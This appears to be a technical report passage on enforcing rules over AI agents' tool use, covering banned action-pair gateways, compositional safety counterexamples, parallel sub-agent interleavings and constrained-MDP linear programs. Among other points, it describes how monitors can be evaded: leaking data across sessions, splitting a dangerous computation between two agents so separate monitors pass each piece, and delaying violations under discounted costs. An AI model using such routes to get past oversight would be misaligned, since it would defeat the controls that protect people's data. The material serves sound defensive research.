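Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, replaces the list of permitted actions with a list X of action pairs that must not occur in the same session. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the action types used so far and blocks any action that would complete a pair in X. Muruaga's composition-soundness theorem covers prohibited outcomes, such as a data leak, that require a particular pair of actions. If X contains at least one required pair for each prohibited outcome, no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of them, because the gateway has already recorded the first action of the pair when the agent proposes the second, and so blocks it.

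The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- X must be complete. In a test on 544 data-stealing attacks from the benchmark InjecAgent, no attack got past the full list, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through.
- The gateway must decide on one action at a time, even when several sub-agents are working.
- X must stay fixed during the session.

The theorem's usefulness depends mostly on whether X is complete, because whoever writes X has the difficult task of deciding which combinations are dangerous. The lists can be short. Muruaga needed three to nine pairs for each domain tested. Correct labels matter as much as the list. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools for exporting data were labeled "write" instead of "send externally".

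The pairs have no order, and the set of used actions only grows. If X contains the pair of r and s, the gateway correctly refuses r, s, but it also refuses s, r and r, c, s. In the original office, it still allows the plan p, s but not r, c, s. Muruaga also proves soundness for ordered lists of two or more actions, which this report calls scattered patterns. With these lists, the gateway would allow s, r but still refuse r, c, s, because the lists have no reset.

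On the AgentDojo benchmark, the full system reduced the share of user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve some blocked actions, and by 13.9 points otherwise. The system has five checks in addition to the one for banned pairs, so these reductions are not due to banned pairs alone.

The set of used actions summarizes a segment, and joining two segments means taking the union of their sets. But Muruaga's gateway discards the set when a session ends, so an attacker can read confidential data in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga tested this attack and lists it as a known limitation. Starting each session from an empty set is justified only if nothing confidential carries over from the previous session. Limits on violations across many sessions raise further problems.

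### Capabilities instead of histories

The same failure can occur when order plays no role. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers sets of capabilities, with rules by which several capabilities jointly produce a new one. A set is safe if nothing forbidden can be derived from it. In the counterexample, u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden f but neither does so alone, so the sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe while their union is not.

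Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, which corresponds to cutting a history. The argument about B applies here too. If safe sets could always be merged, the union of all safe sets would be safe, and the safety rule would reduce to a list of allowed capabilities. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that similar results exist in logic programming and in security research on combined privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply it to agents assembled from separately tested components.

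In this model, an agent never loses a capability once it has it. That suits a decision about which tools to install, but the model can't represent clearing the context. It counts an agent that can both read the file and send outside as unsafe, whatever order the agent does them in. The company would have to remove either r, which doesn't reduce the best permitted value in the original office, or s, which lowers it from 6 to 4.

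This example also contradicts another of Spera's theorems, which says that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding one to a larger set never yields more than adding it to a smaller one. Adding u₂ to the empty set yields one capability, but adding it to {u₁} yields two, because f comes with it. Spera's proof of the guarantee for choosing new capabilities greedily relies on this theorem, so the guarantee is left without a proof. The result about unions doesn't rely on the theorem and is unaffected.

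Joint requirements of this kind seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. That figure covers ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and isn't an estimate of how often tools combine into something harmful.

### Agents that are safe alone

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend the question to whole agents that exchange messages. They define two agents for each number k. Agent αₖ sends k to its partner and stops. Agent βₖ runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, but αᵢ paired with βⱼ is dangerous exactly when i = j.

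Therefore, no set of approved agents can decide which pairs are safe. An exact approval scheme would have to approve α₁ and β₂ because they are safe together, and α₂ and β₁ for the same reason. It would then have approved both α₁ and β₁, which are dangerous together.

"Safe alone" here means only that the agent does no harm on any initial input when no messages arrive. A tester who also sent messages to βₖ could discover the danger. The theorem rules out only schemes that are right about every pair. A cautious scheme could approve only agents that never run the dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. Any two approved agents would then be safe together, but the scheme would reject β₂ even as a partner for α₁. The static allowlist poses the same dilemma, and the remedy is similar. An agent's certificate has to describe how the agent responds to each possible message, just as a segment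 summary describes a segment for each starting state.

They also show how two agents can split a dangerous computation between them. One agent encodes an input x as 2x + a, where a is an odd number. The other decodes the result and then does what the dangerous program would have done with x. Neither piece is equivalent to the dangerous program, so a separate monitor on each agent allows its piece, even if the monitor recognises every exact equivalent. A monitor that reads both agents' records can put the pieces together. The example depends on a strict definition that counts a program as dangerous only if it behaves identically to the known one on every input. The second agent's piece is just the dangerous program with a simple decoding step added at the start, and a sensible reviewer would probably reject it.

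### Sub-agents that act at the same time

When sub-agents work in parallel, their histories can interleave. Suppose two sub-agents share a working context. One reads the file and then clears the context (r, c), while the other searches and then sends the report (p, s). Each history is permitted, and either can follow the other. But there are six ways to interleave them, and in two of these, r, p, s, c and p, r, s, c, the second sub-agent sends the report while the confidential text is still in the context.

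Segment summaries do not reveal this problem. The sequence r, c has the same summary as a single clear, c, but only the single clear can be safely interleaved with p, s in any order when the context starts clean. A summary describes an unbroken segment and omits the intermediate states, in which another sub-agent can act.

One solution is to make r, c indivisible, so that no other action can come between them. Another is to check every possible order in advance, as Zhu and Wang do when an agent's plan combines parallel parts. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of parts. Their checker handled the 720 orders of six independent parts but rejected a plan with 5,040 orders because that exceeded its limit.

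Two sub-agents with ten actions each have 184,756 possible interleavings. A checker can avoid listing them by tracking only how many actions each sub-agent has completed and which of its two states the monitor is in. There are at most 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 such combinations. With ten sub-agents, there are up to about 52 billion. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding the safety of many interacting agents is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely, even when each agent is small enough to check completely.

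Advance checking also requires knowing the sub-agents' plans, but language-model agents often decide as they go. A gate that admits one action at a time needs to check only the order that occurs. The gate must check an action and update the monitor in a single step. If it checks a read and a send simultaneously, it checks both against a clean context and admits both. Actions must also take effect in the order the gate admits them. If it admits s and then r, but the mail program assembles the message only after the read has finished, the confidential text leaves the company even though the log contains the permitted history s, r.

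Some systems save effort by treating certain actions as commuting, which adds the equation ab = ba to the free monoid, so that ab and ba count as one history. A rule then cannot forbid a, b without also forbidding b, a. For example, if a log records only that a read and a send happened in the same second, the company must either forbid both orders and lose the harmless s, r, or permit both and accept the leak from r, s. Muruaga's unordered pairs forbid both orders.

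Two actions can safely commute only if joining their summaries gives the same result in either order. In the office, p commutes with everything, but no two of r, c and s commute. The order of r and s matters because the text passes between them through the working context. An engineer might easily miss this, because one uses the file server and the other the mail server.

Giving each sub-agent its own context, with its own monitor, removes many of these conflicts. If a sub-agent in the state "has read" sends a message, that message counts as a read for the recipient. The monitors need an agreed order only for each sub-agent's own actions and the messages it sends or receives.

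## Solving for a plan with a linear program

A monitor automaton separates permitted histories from forbidden ones, but it doesn't rank the permitted histories. In the original office example, where the agent prepares one report and then stops, the plans (p, s) and (r, c, s) both follow the rule, and the first is better only because its total reward is 6 rather than 5. With so few plans, we can list them all and add up their rewards. But an agent that picks one of 20 actions at each of 30 steps has about 10³⁹ possible action sequences, even before accounting for chance.

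A linear program avoids this problem by using one unknown for each combination of situation and action, instead of one for each plan. Each unknown is how often, on average, the agent takes that action in that situation. The expected reward and the probability of breaking the rule are both simple sums of these unknowns.

### The product model

The situations have to include whatever the rule depends on, so the method starts by pairing environment states with monitor states. Suppose the environment is in state s, the monitor is in state q and the agent takes action a. The environment moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), just as it would without a monitor. The monitor moves to δ(q, a), the entry in its table for q and a. The probability of going from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is therefore

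T(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, a), and 0 otherwise.

The rewards carry over unchanged. (In general formulas like this one, s stands for an environment state. In the office, s is still the action of sending.)

Everything in this formula depends only on the current pair and the chosen action, as the Markov property requires. Earlier actions matter to the rule only through q. A violation also becomes an ordinary cost, since sending has cost 1 in "material in hand, has read" and cost 0 in "material in hand, clean".

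Brafman and colleagues use the same construction for rewards that depend on history. They describe the idea as well known and say the main question is how to add as little to the state as possible, since the running time of most solution methods depends on the number of states. The office has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, but the agent can reach only six. The episode is over in three of those, so the agent has to choose an action in only the other three.

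### Occupancy variables and flow equations

The occupancy x(s, q, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a while the environment is in state s and the monitor is in state q. If the model has a discount factor γ, an action taken at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The linear program for the office has eight of these variables.

| Variable | Environment state | Monitor state | Action | Reward |
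| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | start | clean | r | 4 |
| x₂ | start | clean | p | 1 |
| x₃ | material in hand | has read | c | −4 |
| x₄ | material in hand | has read | s | 5 |
| x₅ | material in hand | has read | stop | 0 |
| x₆ | material in hand | clean | c | −4 |
| x₇ | material in hand | clean | s | 5 |
| x₈ | material in hand | clean | stop | 0 |

Not every list of eight numbers describes a possible policy. An agent can't send uncleared material more often than it has read the file, for example. The flow equations rule out such lists by requiring that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, where starting a run in a state counts as entering it:

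Σₐ x(s′, q′, a) = β(s′, q′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, q, a).

Here β(s′, q′) is the probability that a run starts in that state, and the sum on the right covers all s, q and a with δ(q, a) = q′. There is one equation for each state in which the agent can act. With γ = 1, the office has three:

x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = x₁

x₆ + x₇ + x₈ = x₂ + x₃ + x₆

All eight variables must be at least 0, and the quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

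4x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃ + 5x₄ − 4x₆ + 5x₇.

These expressions are linear because they only multiply the unknowns by known numbers (the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting distribution) and add the results. They would not be linear if the unknowns were the policy's probabilities, because the chance of r, s would be the probability of choosing r at the start times the probability of choosing s afterwards, a product of two unknowns. Here, the single variable x₄ stands for that product.

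An occupancy is an expected count, so it can exceed 1. Suppose the public search finds nothing one time in five and leaves the agent at the start. The first equation becomes x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.2x₂, and only 0.8x₂ flows to "material in hand". For an agent that searches until it finds something, x₂ = 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The variable x₆ stands for clearing a context that is already clean, which returns the agent to the same state. Because of this loop, x₆ appears on both sides of the third equation and cancels out, so the flow equations put no upper limit on it. It is zero in the best solution only because clearing has a reward of −4. If clearing earned even a small positive reward, the program would have no finite optimum, because the agent could collect that reward forever.

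A discount factor below 1 or a limit on the number of steps prevents this. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step limit and gives every step its own occupancies and flow equations. No state can then feed back into itself, but a run of up to 50 steps needs 50 times as many variables.

### Adding the rule

To make the rule a hard constraint, the designer sets to zero every variable whose action completes the pattern. These are the variables x(s, q, a) where q is a live state and δ(q, a) is "violated". In the office example, this gives one equation, x₄ = 0. Deleting these variables instead has the same effect and makes the program smaller.

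The flow equations also rule out earlier actions that would leave the agent with only banned ones. Suppose the office had neither c nor stop, so the agent could only send after reading the file. The second equation would shrink to x₄ = x₁, and x₄ = 0 would force x₁ = 0, so no solution would include reading the file. The program therefore avoids dead ends without a separate look-ahead calculation. If every route from the start leads to a dead end, the equations have no solution and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. With γ = 1, the program also excludes a policy that obeys the rule only by looping forever, because its occupancies are infinite.

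A budget constraint uses the same variables but limits their sum:

Σ x(s, q, a) ≤ d, over all live q with δ(q, a) = "violated".

In the office example, the constraint x₄ ≤ 0.1 limits violations to one run in ten. If γ = 1 and the violated state is absorbing, meaning the monitor never leaves it, each run can complete the pattern at most once, so the sum equals the violation probability. If the monitor returned to "clean" after each violation, one run with ten violations would add as much to the sum as ten runs with one each. A discount factor below 1 also makes the sum differ from the probability, because a late violation counts as less than one.

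### The office, solved

| Variable | No rule | Hard constraint, x₄ = 0 | Budget constraint, x₄ ≤ 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ (start: r) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x₂ (start: p) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| x₃ (has read: c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ (has read: s) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x₅ (has read: stop) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ (clean: c) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ (clean: s) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| x₈ (clean: stop) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 9 | 6 | 6.3 |

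The last figure is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.3.

A short calculation shows that no policy does better in any of the three columns. By the third flow equation, x₇ is at most x₂ + x₃, so the expected reward is at most 4x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ + 5x₄. By the second, x₃ is at most x₁ − x₄, which brings the bound to 5x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₄. Since x₂ = 1 − x₁, this equals 6 − x₁ + 4x₄, and since x₁ is at least x₄, it follows that

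expected reward ≤ 6 + 3x₄.

Putting in 1, 0 and 0.1 for x₄ gives 9, 6 and 6.3.

The occupancies still have to become instructions for the agent. The probability of choosing a in state (s, q) is its share of all the actions taken there:

π(a | s, q) = x(s, q, a) / Σ_b x(s, q, b).

Under the budget, the agent reads the file with probability 0.1/1 = 0.1 and searches with probability 0.9/1 = 0.9. If it has read the file, it sends with probability 0.1/0.1 = 1, so it breaks the rule in every run in which it reads the file. If it has searched, it also sends with probability 0.9/0.9 = 1.

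The division matters more when the agent can return to a state. With the search that comes back empty one time in five, the budget solution has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The agent should then read with probability 0.1/1.225, or about 0.082, each time it is at the start. Because it may return there, its total chance of reading at some point in the run is 0.1.

The formula gives 0/0 for a state that the agent never visits. Under the hard constraint, "material in hand, has read" is such a state. Any action is mathematically acceptable there, since the computed policy never reaches it. A real agent might still end up in that state, for example if a colleague pastes the file into its context, so the designer should assign it c or stop.

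### What the rule costs

The 3 in the bound 6 + 3x₄ is the dual price, or shadow price, of the budget constraint. It is the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the limit on violation probability increases. Raising the limit by one percentage point adds 0.03 to that reward. In the office, this rate is constant for limits from 0 to 1.

Replacing the limit with a penalty also gives the limit's shadow price. Suppose we subtract λ from the agent's total for each violation and add 0.1λ for its allowance. Before adding 0.1λ, the plan r, s is worth 9 − λ and the plan p, s is worth 6. At λ = 2 the best total is 7 + 0.2 = 7.2, and at λ = 4 it is 6 + 0.4 = 6.4. The lowest best total is 6.3, at λ = 3, which matches the solution of the constrained problem.

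In *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024) write the general problem as a game of this kind, in which one player chooses occupancies and the other sets the penalties. They use the standard result that the value of the game equals the constrained optimum if some policy stays strictly below every limit. In the office example, the plan p, s stays strictly below a limit of 0.1. No policy can stay strictly below a limit of 0, but the equality still holds for a finite linear program that has an optimum. The optimal penalty is then not unique, because any penalty of 3 or more gives the value 6.

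The flow equations also have dual variables, which are the values of being in each state. With a penalty of 3, clean material is worth 5 and uncleared material is worth 5 − 3 = 2. The start is worth 6 either way, since the route through uncleared material gives 4 + 2 and the route through clean material gives 1 + 5.

That tie explains why a penalty in the reward can't replace a budget. With any penalty other than 3, it is best to use the same plan in every run. At exactly 3, all mixtures of the plans r, s and p, s are equally good, so maximising the penalised reward doesn't single out the mixture that violates in a tenth of runs.

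The shadow price can help the company judge whether the limit itself is sensible. In the office, the best limit is 0 if the company thinks a leak does more harm than 3 units of reward can make up for, and 1 if it thinks the harm is smaller. A limit of 0.1 is not best in either case. In larger models, the shadow price usually falls as the limit loosens, because the policy first uses the violations that add the most reward, so an intermediate limit can make sense.

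### Why a budget can require randomisation

In the office example, every deterministic policy breaks the rule either always or never. With a limit of 0.1, only those that never break it are allowed, and the best of them is worth 6. A randomized policy gains an extra 0.3 by using r, s in a tenth of runs. A hard constraint doesn't require randomness, because it only deletes actions from the product model, and an MDP without further constraints always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

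The trade-off can also arise without a forbidden pattern. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two targets and three actions. The first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. The second action reaches only the second target, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. Suppose the plan must reach the first target with probability at least 0.55. The only single action that meets this requirement never reaches the second target, but choosing between the first and third actions with equal probability reaches the first target with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.25.

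The number of random choices can be small. If a linear program of this kind has a best solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. The office example has three flow equations and one budget, so four positive variables are enough, and the solution in the table has four. Each of the three states the agent visits needs at least one, and the remaining variable provides the second option at the start.

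In general, k budget constraints require at most k extra actions, so the policy needs to randomise in at most k states, however large the model is. Simplex solvers return a solution of this type. Other methods may return one with more randomness if several solutions are equally good.

### Several requirements with probabilities attached

A designer may have more than one temporal requirement, each with its own minimum probability. Etessami and colleagues first combine the model with automata, so that satisfying a requirement becomes reaching a set of target states. If the agent never leaves the target states, their linear program uses the same flow equations as the office example, plus a sum for each requirement of the flow into its targets. A run enters these targets at most once, so each sum is the probability of reaching them, as with the absorbing violated state.

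The method has no discount factor, so it has to handle infinite visits. It removes the states from which no target is reachable, and the search can then provably leave out policies that stay forever in the remaining states. The main theorem about target states is that if any policy meets the required probabilities, even one that uses the whole history, then the linear program has a solution that meets them, and the division formula turns that solution into a policy that depends only on the current state.

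However, a policy may need memory even before the automata are added. In another of the paper's examples, the agent must have some chance of visiting a state labelled P₁ infinitely often, and also some chance of visiting a state labelled P₂ infinitely often. If a memoryless policy gives the turn towards P₂ any positive probability, the agent will eventually take it and never return to P₁. The agent has to toss a coin once, when it first reaches P₁, and remember the result. Monitor states provide this kind of memory in the product model.

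The whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the model. Listing every best trade-off between two requirements may take longer, because the number of corners on the trade-off curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, as Etessami and colleagues show. Computing an approximate curve is still fast.

Xuan and Wang, in *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, study a case in which the agent can complete one requirement and then the other. The agent maximises the probability of completing one task, such as visiting A and then B, while completing a second task, which they call the safety constraint, with probability at least τ. A budget on a forbidden pattern fits this form if every run ends. In the office, the second task would be to finish without completing the pattern, with τ = 0.9.

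Their introductory example shows both complications. The agent starts in one of two places with equal probability and must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. From the first place, action α finishes the task for good. Action β reaches a checkpoint one time in ten, and the agent ends up back in its starting place either way. It should repeat β until it has visited the checkpoint, which takes ten tries on average, and then take α. It needs to remember the visit because it is in the same place before and after. From the second place, α finishes the task and β reaches a checkpoint, but the agent can't do both. It should choose α with probability 0.2 and β with probability 0.8. Overall, the agent then visits a checkpoint with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, as required, and finishes the task with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

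Xuan and Wang prove that a simple switching policy is always enough. The agent follows a mixed policy, which may randomise, until it completes either requirement. It then switches to the policy that gives it the best chance of completing the other. Switching loses nothing, because later actions can't undo the completed requirement. The product model contains one automaton for each requirement, so the agent can tell from the current state which policy applies.

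Only the mixed policy needs the constrained program. The highest probabilities of success after a switch come from solving ordinary single-target problems, and they enter the program as constants. The printed formula for the constraint contains an error that affects implementations. Some of its terms should count runs that complete the main task first and then meet the constraint, but they repeat the corresponding terms of the objective, so the two targets are swapped.

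Xuan and Wang tested the method on a 4-by-5 grid. Half of the cells are barriers, and an agent that enters one can no longer succeed. In some of the other cells, a move takes the agent sideways one time in five, often into a barrier. The task was to visit A and then B, and the constraint was to visit C. Their automata have 3 and 2 states, so the full product has 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 states and, with four actions, 480 variables.

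For τ up to about 0.21, the constraint did not affect the solution, so its dual value was zero. Above that, the agent accepted a lower chance of completing the task to raise its chance of reaching C, and above 0.64 no policy could meet the constraint. The mixed policy randomised only in the cell marked A. This can be predicted from the count of positive variables, since there is only one constraint, although Xuan and Wang present it as a key finding of the experiment. Each program took about 0.002 seconds to solve.

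### How large the program gets

A program with 480 variables is tiny. The number of variables is the number of environment states times the number of monitor states times the number of actions, and the monitor is usually what makes it explode. Take an agent with 1,000 environment states, 20 actions and the twenty separate file rules, whose monitor has 1,048,576 live states. The product is

1,000 × 1,048,576 × 20 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ variables,

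with about a billion flow equations. Storing one ordinary eight-byte number for each variable takes about 168 gigabytes, before any of the coefficients. Polynomial time is little comfort when the input is this large.

Reachability pruning leaves out the states that the agent can never enter. In the office, 9 pairs and 5 actions would give 45 variables, but only eight correspond to something the agent can do. The savings can be much larger with the file rules. If the agent can open at most three of the twenty files in any task, the monitor can be in only 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 live states. That leaves about 27 million variables, a reduction by a factor of almost 800. A hard constraint prunes a little more because it removes the violated state and everything after it.

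Minimisation merges monitor states that have the same permitted continuations. It can't shrink the monitor for twenty files and twenty firms, which needs all its live states. But if the agent must withhold all twenty files from the same firm, the designer might write one rule for each file and get a combined monitor with more than a million live states. Minimisation reduces this monitor to the two live states it needs, so the program has only 40,000 variables.

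With Brafman and colleagues' construction, a designer can add a rule by minimising only the new automaton. Minimising each automaton separately doesn't help here, because all twenty are already as small as they can be. The designer has to either merge the twenty kinds of violation into one and minimise the combined automaton, or write a single rule from the start that covers reading any of the files.

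Even with both techniques, there can be too many states to list. Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, avoid building the full product. Their planner looks for the lowest-cost policy that is certain to reach a goal and satisfies each temporal rule with a probability in a given range. A range of exactly 1 makes the rule a hard constraint, while a wider range lets the policy break it with limited probability.

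The planner starts with a small linear program around the initial state. It treats states at the edge of the explored region as temporary exits and uses optimistic estimates of the cost and the chances of success beyond them. After solving the program, the planner explores only the edge states that the solution uses, then solves a larger program. It stops when all the flow from the start reaches real goals. Because the estimates are never worse than the true values, a solution that no longer depends on them is also the best one for the full product.

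In one of the two test problems, the robots Wall-e and Eve move along a corridor with four to seven rooms. Once together, they must stay together with certainty. With probability at least 0.8, Wall-e must also avoid visiting any room twice, except possibly the last. The other problem is a factory whose machines must hand over to one another in the right order. Within limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, the planner solved problems that Prism could not solve. Prism is a leading verification program that builds the full product first.

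Here too, keeping track of past events made the problem much larger. With six rooms, the automaton for Wall-e's rule about repeat visits had 112 states, and the estimates for that rule took 19,863 variables, about 40% of the final program. The variant that did best overall used the detailed estimates only for automata with fewer than 100 states.

Baumgartner and colleagues say in a later correction that the paper's bound on worst-case complexity is wrong and that the corrected algorithm has a higher complexity. Their proofs that the method returns an optimal policy whenever a suitable one exists still hold. In *Progression Heuristics for Planning with Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, Mallett, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2021) developed further estimates and report that, with these, heuristic search outperformed verification programs by a wider margin on such problems.

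## What the linear program's guarantee covers and how it fails

In the office example, the best policy under a budget of 0.1 has a value of 6.3. It keeps to the limit on average, but it always breaks the rule once the agent has read the file. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company meant by "at most 0.1".

### Three promises

A hard constraint applies to every run, while a budget constraint limits only the average number of violations expected from the start. A subprocess constraint falls between the two. It requires that, from every point a run can reach, the expected number of violations from then on is low.

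*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the strictest kind of constraint as one that requires a run's total cost to stay within a threshold with probability 1. With a threshold of 0, this is the office's hard constraint, x₄ = 0.

Now suppose the limit of 0.1 must also hold after the agent has read the file. The agent may then send uncleared text with probability at most 0.1. Otherwise, its best option is to clear and then send, for −4 + 5 = 1. The reading branch is worth at most

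4 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4,

so the best plan is p, s.

| Constraint | Condition in the office | Best expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | x₄ = 0 | 6 |
| Budget of 0.1 | x₄ ≤ 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Subprocess limit of 0.1 | x₄ ≤ 0.1 and x₄ ≤ 0.1x₁ | 6 |

With a subprocess limit of d, the reading branch is worth 5 + 4d, so reading pays only if d is above 0.25.

The gap between a budget and a subprocess constraint can arise even when a policy doesn't randomise. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must keep its expected wheel damage to 5 or less. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B but may be rocky. Half the time, the rover's sensors suggest that A is probably rocky, which puts the expected damage from entering it at 8. The other half, they suggest that it probably isn't, which puts the expected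 damage at 2. The average is 5, so the best policy always enters A, even when the expected damage there is 8 and B would keep it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

They also point out that such policies work badly when the agent replans. If the office agent solves its program again after reading, with the same limit of 0.1, it will usually clear its context and miss the reward of 9 that was its reason for reading. It still reads in a tenth of runs, so its average reward is 0.1 × 5.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.94, which is less than the 6 it would get by never reading.

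A budget restrains the agent less in rarer branches. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) describe a person who wants to limit the time they spend broke and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because such a rare branch hardly affects the average time spent broke.

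### Subprocess-constrained MDPs

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the strongest general treatment of limits that hold from every point. Write h for a history that ends in state xₜ, recording the states as well as the actions. The policy must satisfy

E[ Σₖ γᵏ C(xₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) | h ] ≤ θ(xₜ)

for every history h that it can reach, where k runs from 0 upwards. The threshold θ depends only on the current state, and the discount factor γ must be strictly below 1.

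The office has γ = 1, so it needs a small adjustment to fit Gan and Mandal's assumptions. The finished states now loop forever with no reward or cost, and γ becomes 0.99. The product model already has a separate state for "material in hand, has read", which can have a threshold of 0.1. The threshold at the start should be 0.099, because a send is one step away and is therefore discounted once. Gan and Mandal also assume rewards between −1 and 1, so we divide the office's rewards by 5, which doesn't change which plan is best. In the original units, p, s is now worth 5.95 and the reading branch at most about 5.34, so the conclusion still holds.

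A stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, can lose reward here, although it loses nothing in an ordinary CMDP with one discount factor. In Gan and Mandal's example, a run starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ either way. At s₃, action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action a has neither. The threshold is 0 at s₁ and 1 elsewhere. A stationary policy must never choose b, because the run might have started in s₁, so it earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose b when the run started in s₂ and earn γ/2 on average. A monitor that recorded the starting state would solve this case, but a designer doesn't generally know in advance which facts the policy should remember.

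Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and at least one condition in every clause must hold. A run starts at a random clause, and the agent picks one of its conditions and moves to the state for that variable. There it chooses one of two actions, which stand for true and false. The rewards and thresholds give the agent the full reward only if this choice matches the condition. A stationary policy has to treat the variable the same way whichever clause came before, so a good policy gives a solution to the puzzle. A policy with memory avoids this difficulty because it can treat the variable as true after one clause and false after another.

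Gan and Mandal's algorithm therefore allows memory. For each state, it keeps the set of pairs of expected reward and expected cost that might be achievable from there:

1. Start with a square large enough to contain every possible pair.
2. Remove the pairs whose cost exceeds the state's threshold, and those that no mixture of actions can produce from the pairs still available at the next states.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, rounding to a grid so that the process ends.
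4. Choose the pair with the highest reward at the start. At each step of the run, split the current pair into action probabilities and a new target pair for each possible next state.

The agent only has to remember its current target pair, no matter how long the history is. The resulting policy earns within ε of the best policy that stays within every limit, and exceeds each limit by at most δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the model's size, 1/ε and 1/δ.

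Even with a fixed discount factor, the method can require a very large grid. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the grid has about 4 trillion points for each state. Gan and Mandal's code searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point, but the instance they show has only four states and five actions. The tolerance δ also makes the method unsuitable for hard constraints, so a designer should still impose those by deleting actions.

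Some requirements lie between a budget and a subprocess constraint. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) studies rules that nest one probability bound inside another. In the office example, such a rule might require that, with probability at least 0.9, a run stays in states from which the probability of a violation is at most 0.1. The 6.3 policy meets this rule exactly, because a tenth of its runs enter a state where that probability is higher. Raising the outer bound from 0.9 to 1 gives the subprocess constraint. The paper's algorithm finds a policy whenever some policy satisfies every bound by a margin. No policy can exceed a probability of 1, so this guarantee does not cover the subprocess constraint.

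### What a discount factor hides

With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen at step 50 adds only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 to the expected cost. A limit of 0.01 on that cost therefore allows a single certain violation at step 44 or any later step.

If the designer discounts costs but not rewards, an optimiser will delay a violation to reduce its cost. For example, if the office agent can also check its calendar, it can read the file, check the calendar 43 times and then send, for the full reward of 9. The discounted cost is 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097, which is within the limit.

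*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that when a run can incur the cost only once, the discounted sum is the probability of a violation by step h, averaged over all h with weights (1 − γ)γʰ. This average equals the probability of a violation in a run that has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. With γ = 0.9, such runs last ten steps on average, so the limit guarantees little about a run of fifty steps. A discounted limit makes sense if early violations matter more than late ones, which is how *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) interprets it for small γ, but leaking a file does as much harm at step 50 as at step 1.

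The simplest fix is to stop discounting. *FISAR* (2020) uses a cost of 0 or 1 and a discount factor of 1 over a finite number of steps. If the designer still discounts the rewards, the ordinary linear program no longer works, because the two discount factors give different occupancies for the same policy. In *PROSH* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli note that there may then be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

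Giving each step its own variables, as Li and colleagues do, solves both problems. Let xₜ(s, q, a) be the undiscounted probability that the agent takes action a at step t in state (s, q). The program is then to maximise

Σₜ γᵗ Σ R(s, a) xₜ(s, q, a)

subject to the flow equations for each step and

Σₜ Σ xₜ(s, q, a) ≤ d, over all live q with δ(q, a) = "violated".

Here δ is again the monitor's transition table. The violation that is certain to occur at step 50 now counts as 1, which exceeds the limit. The resulting policy may depend on the step number.

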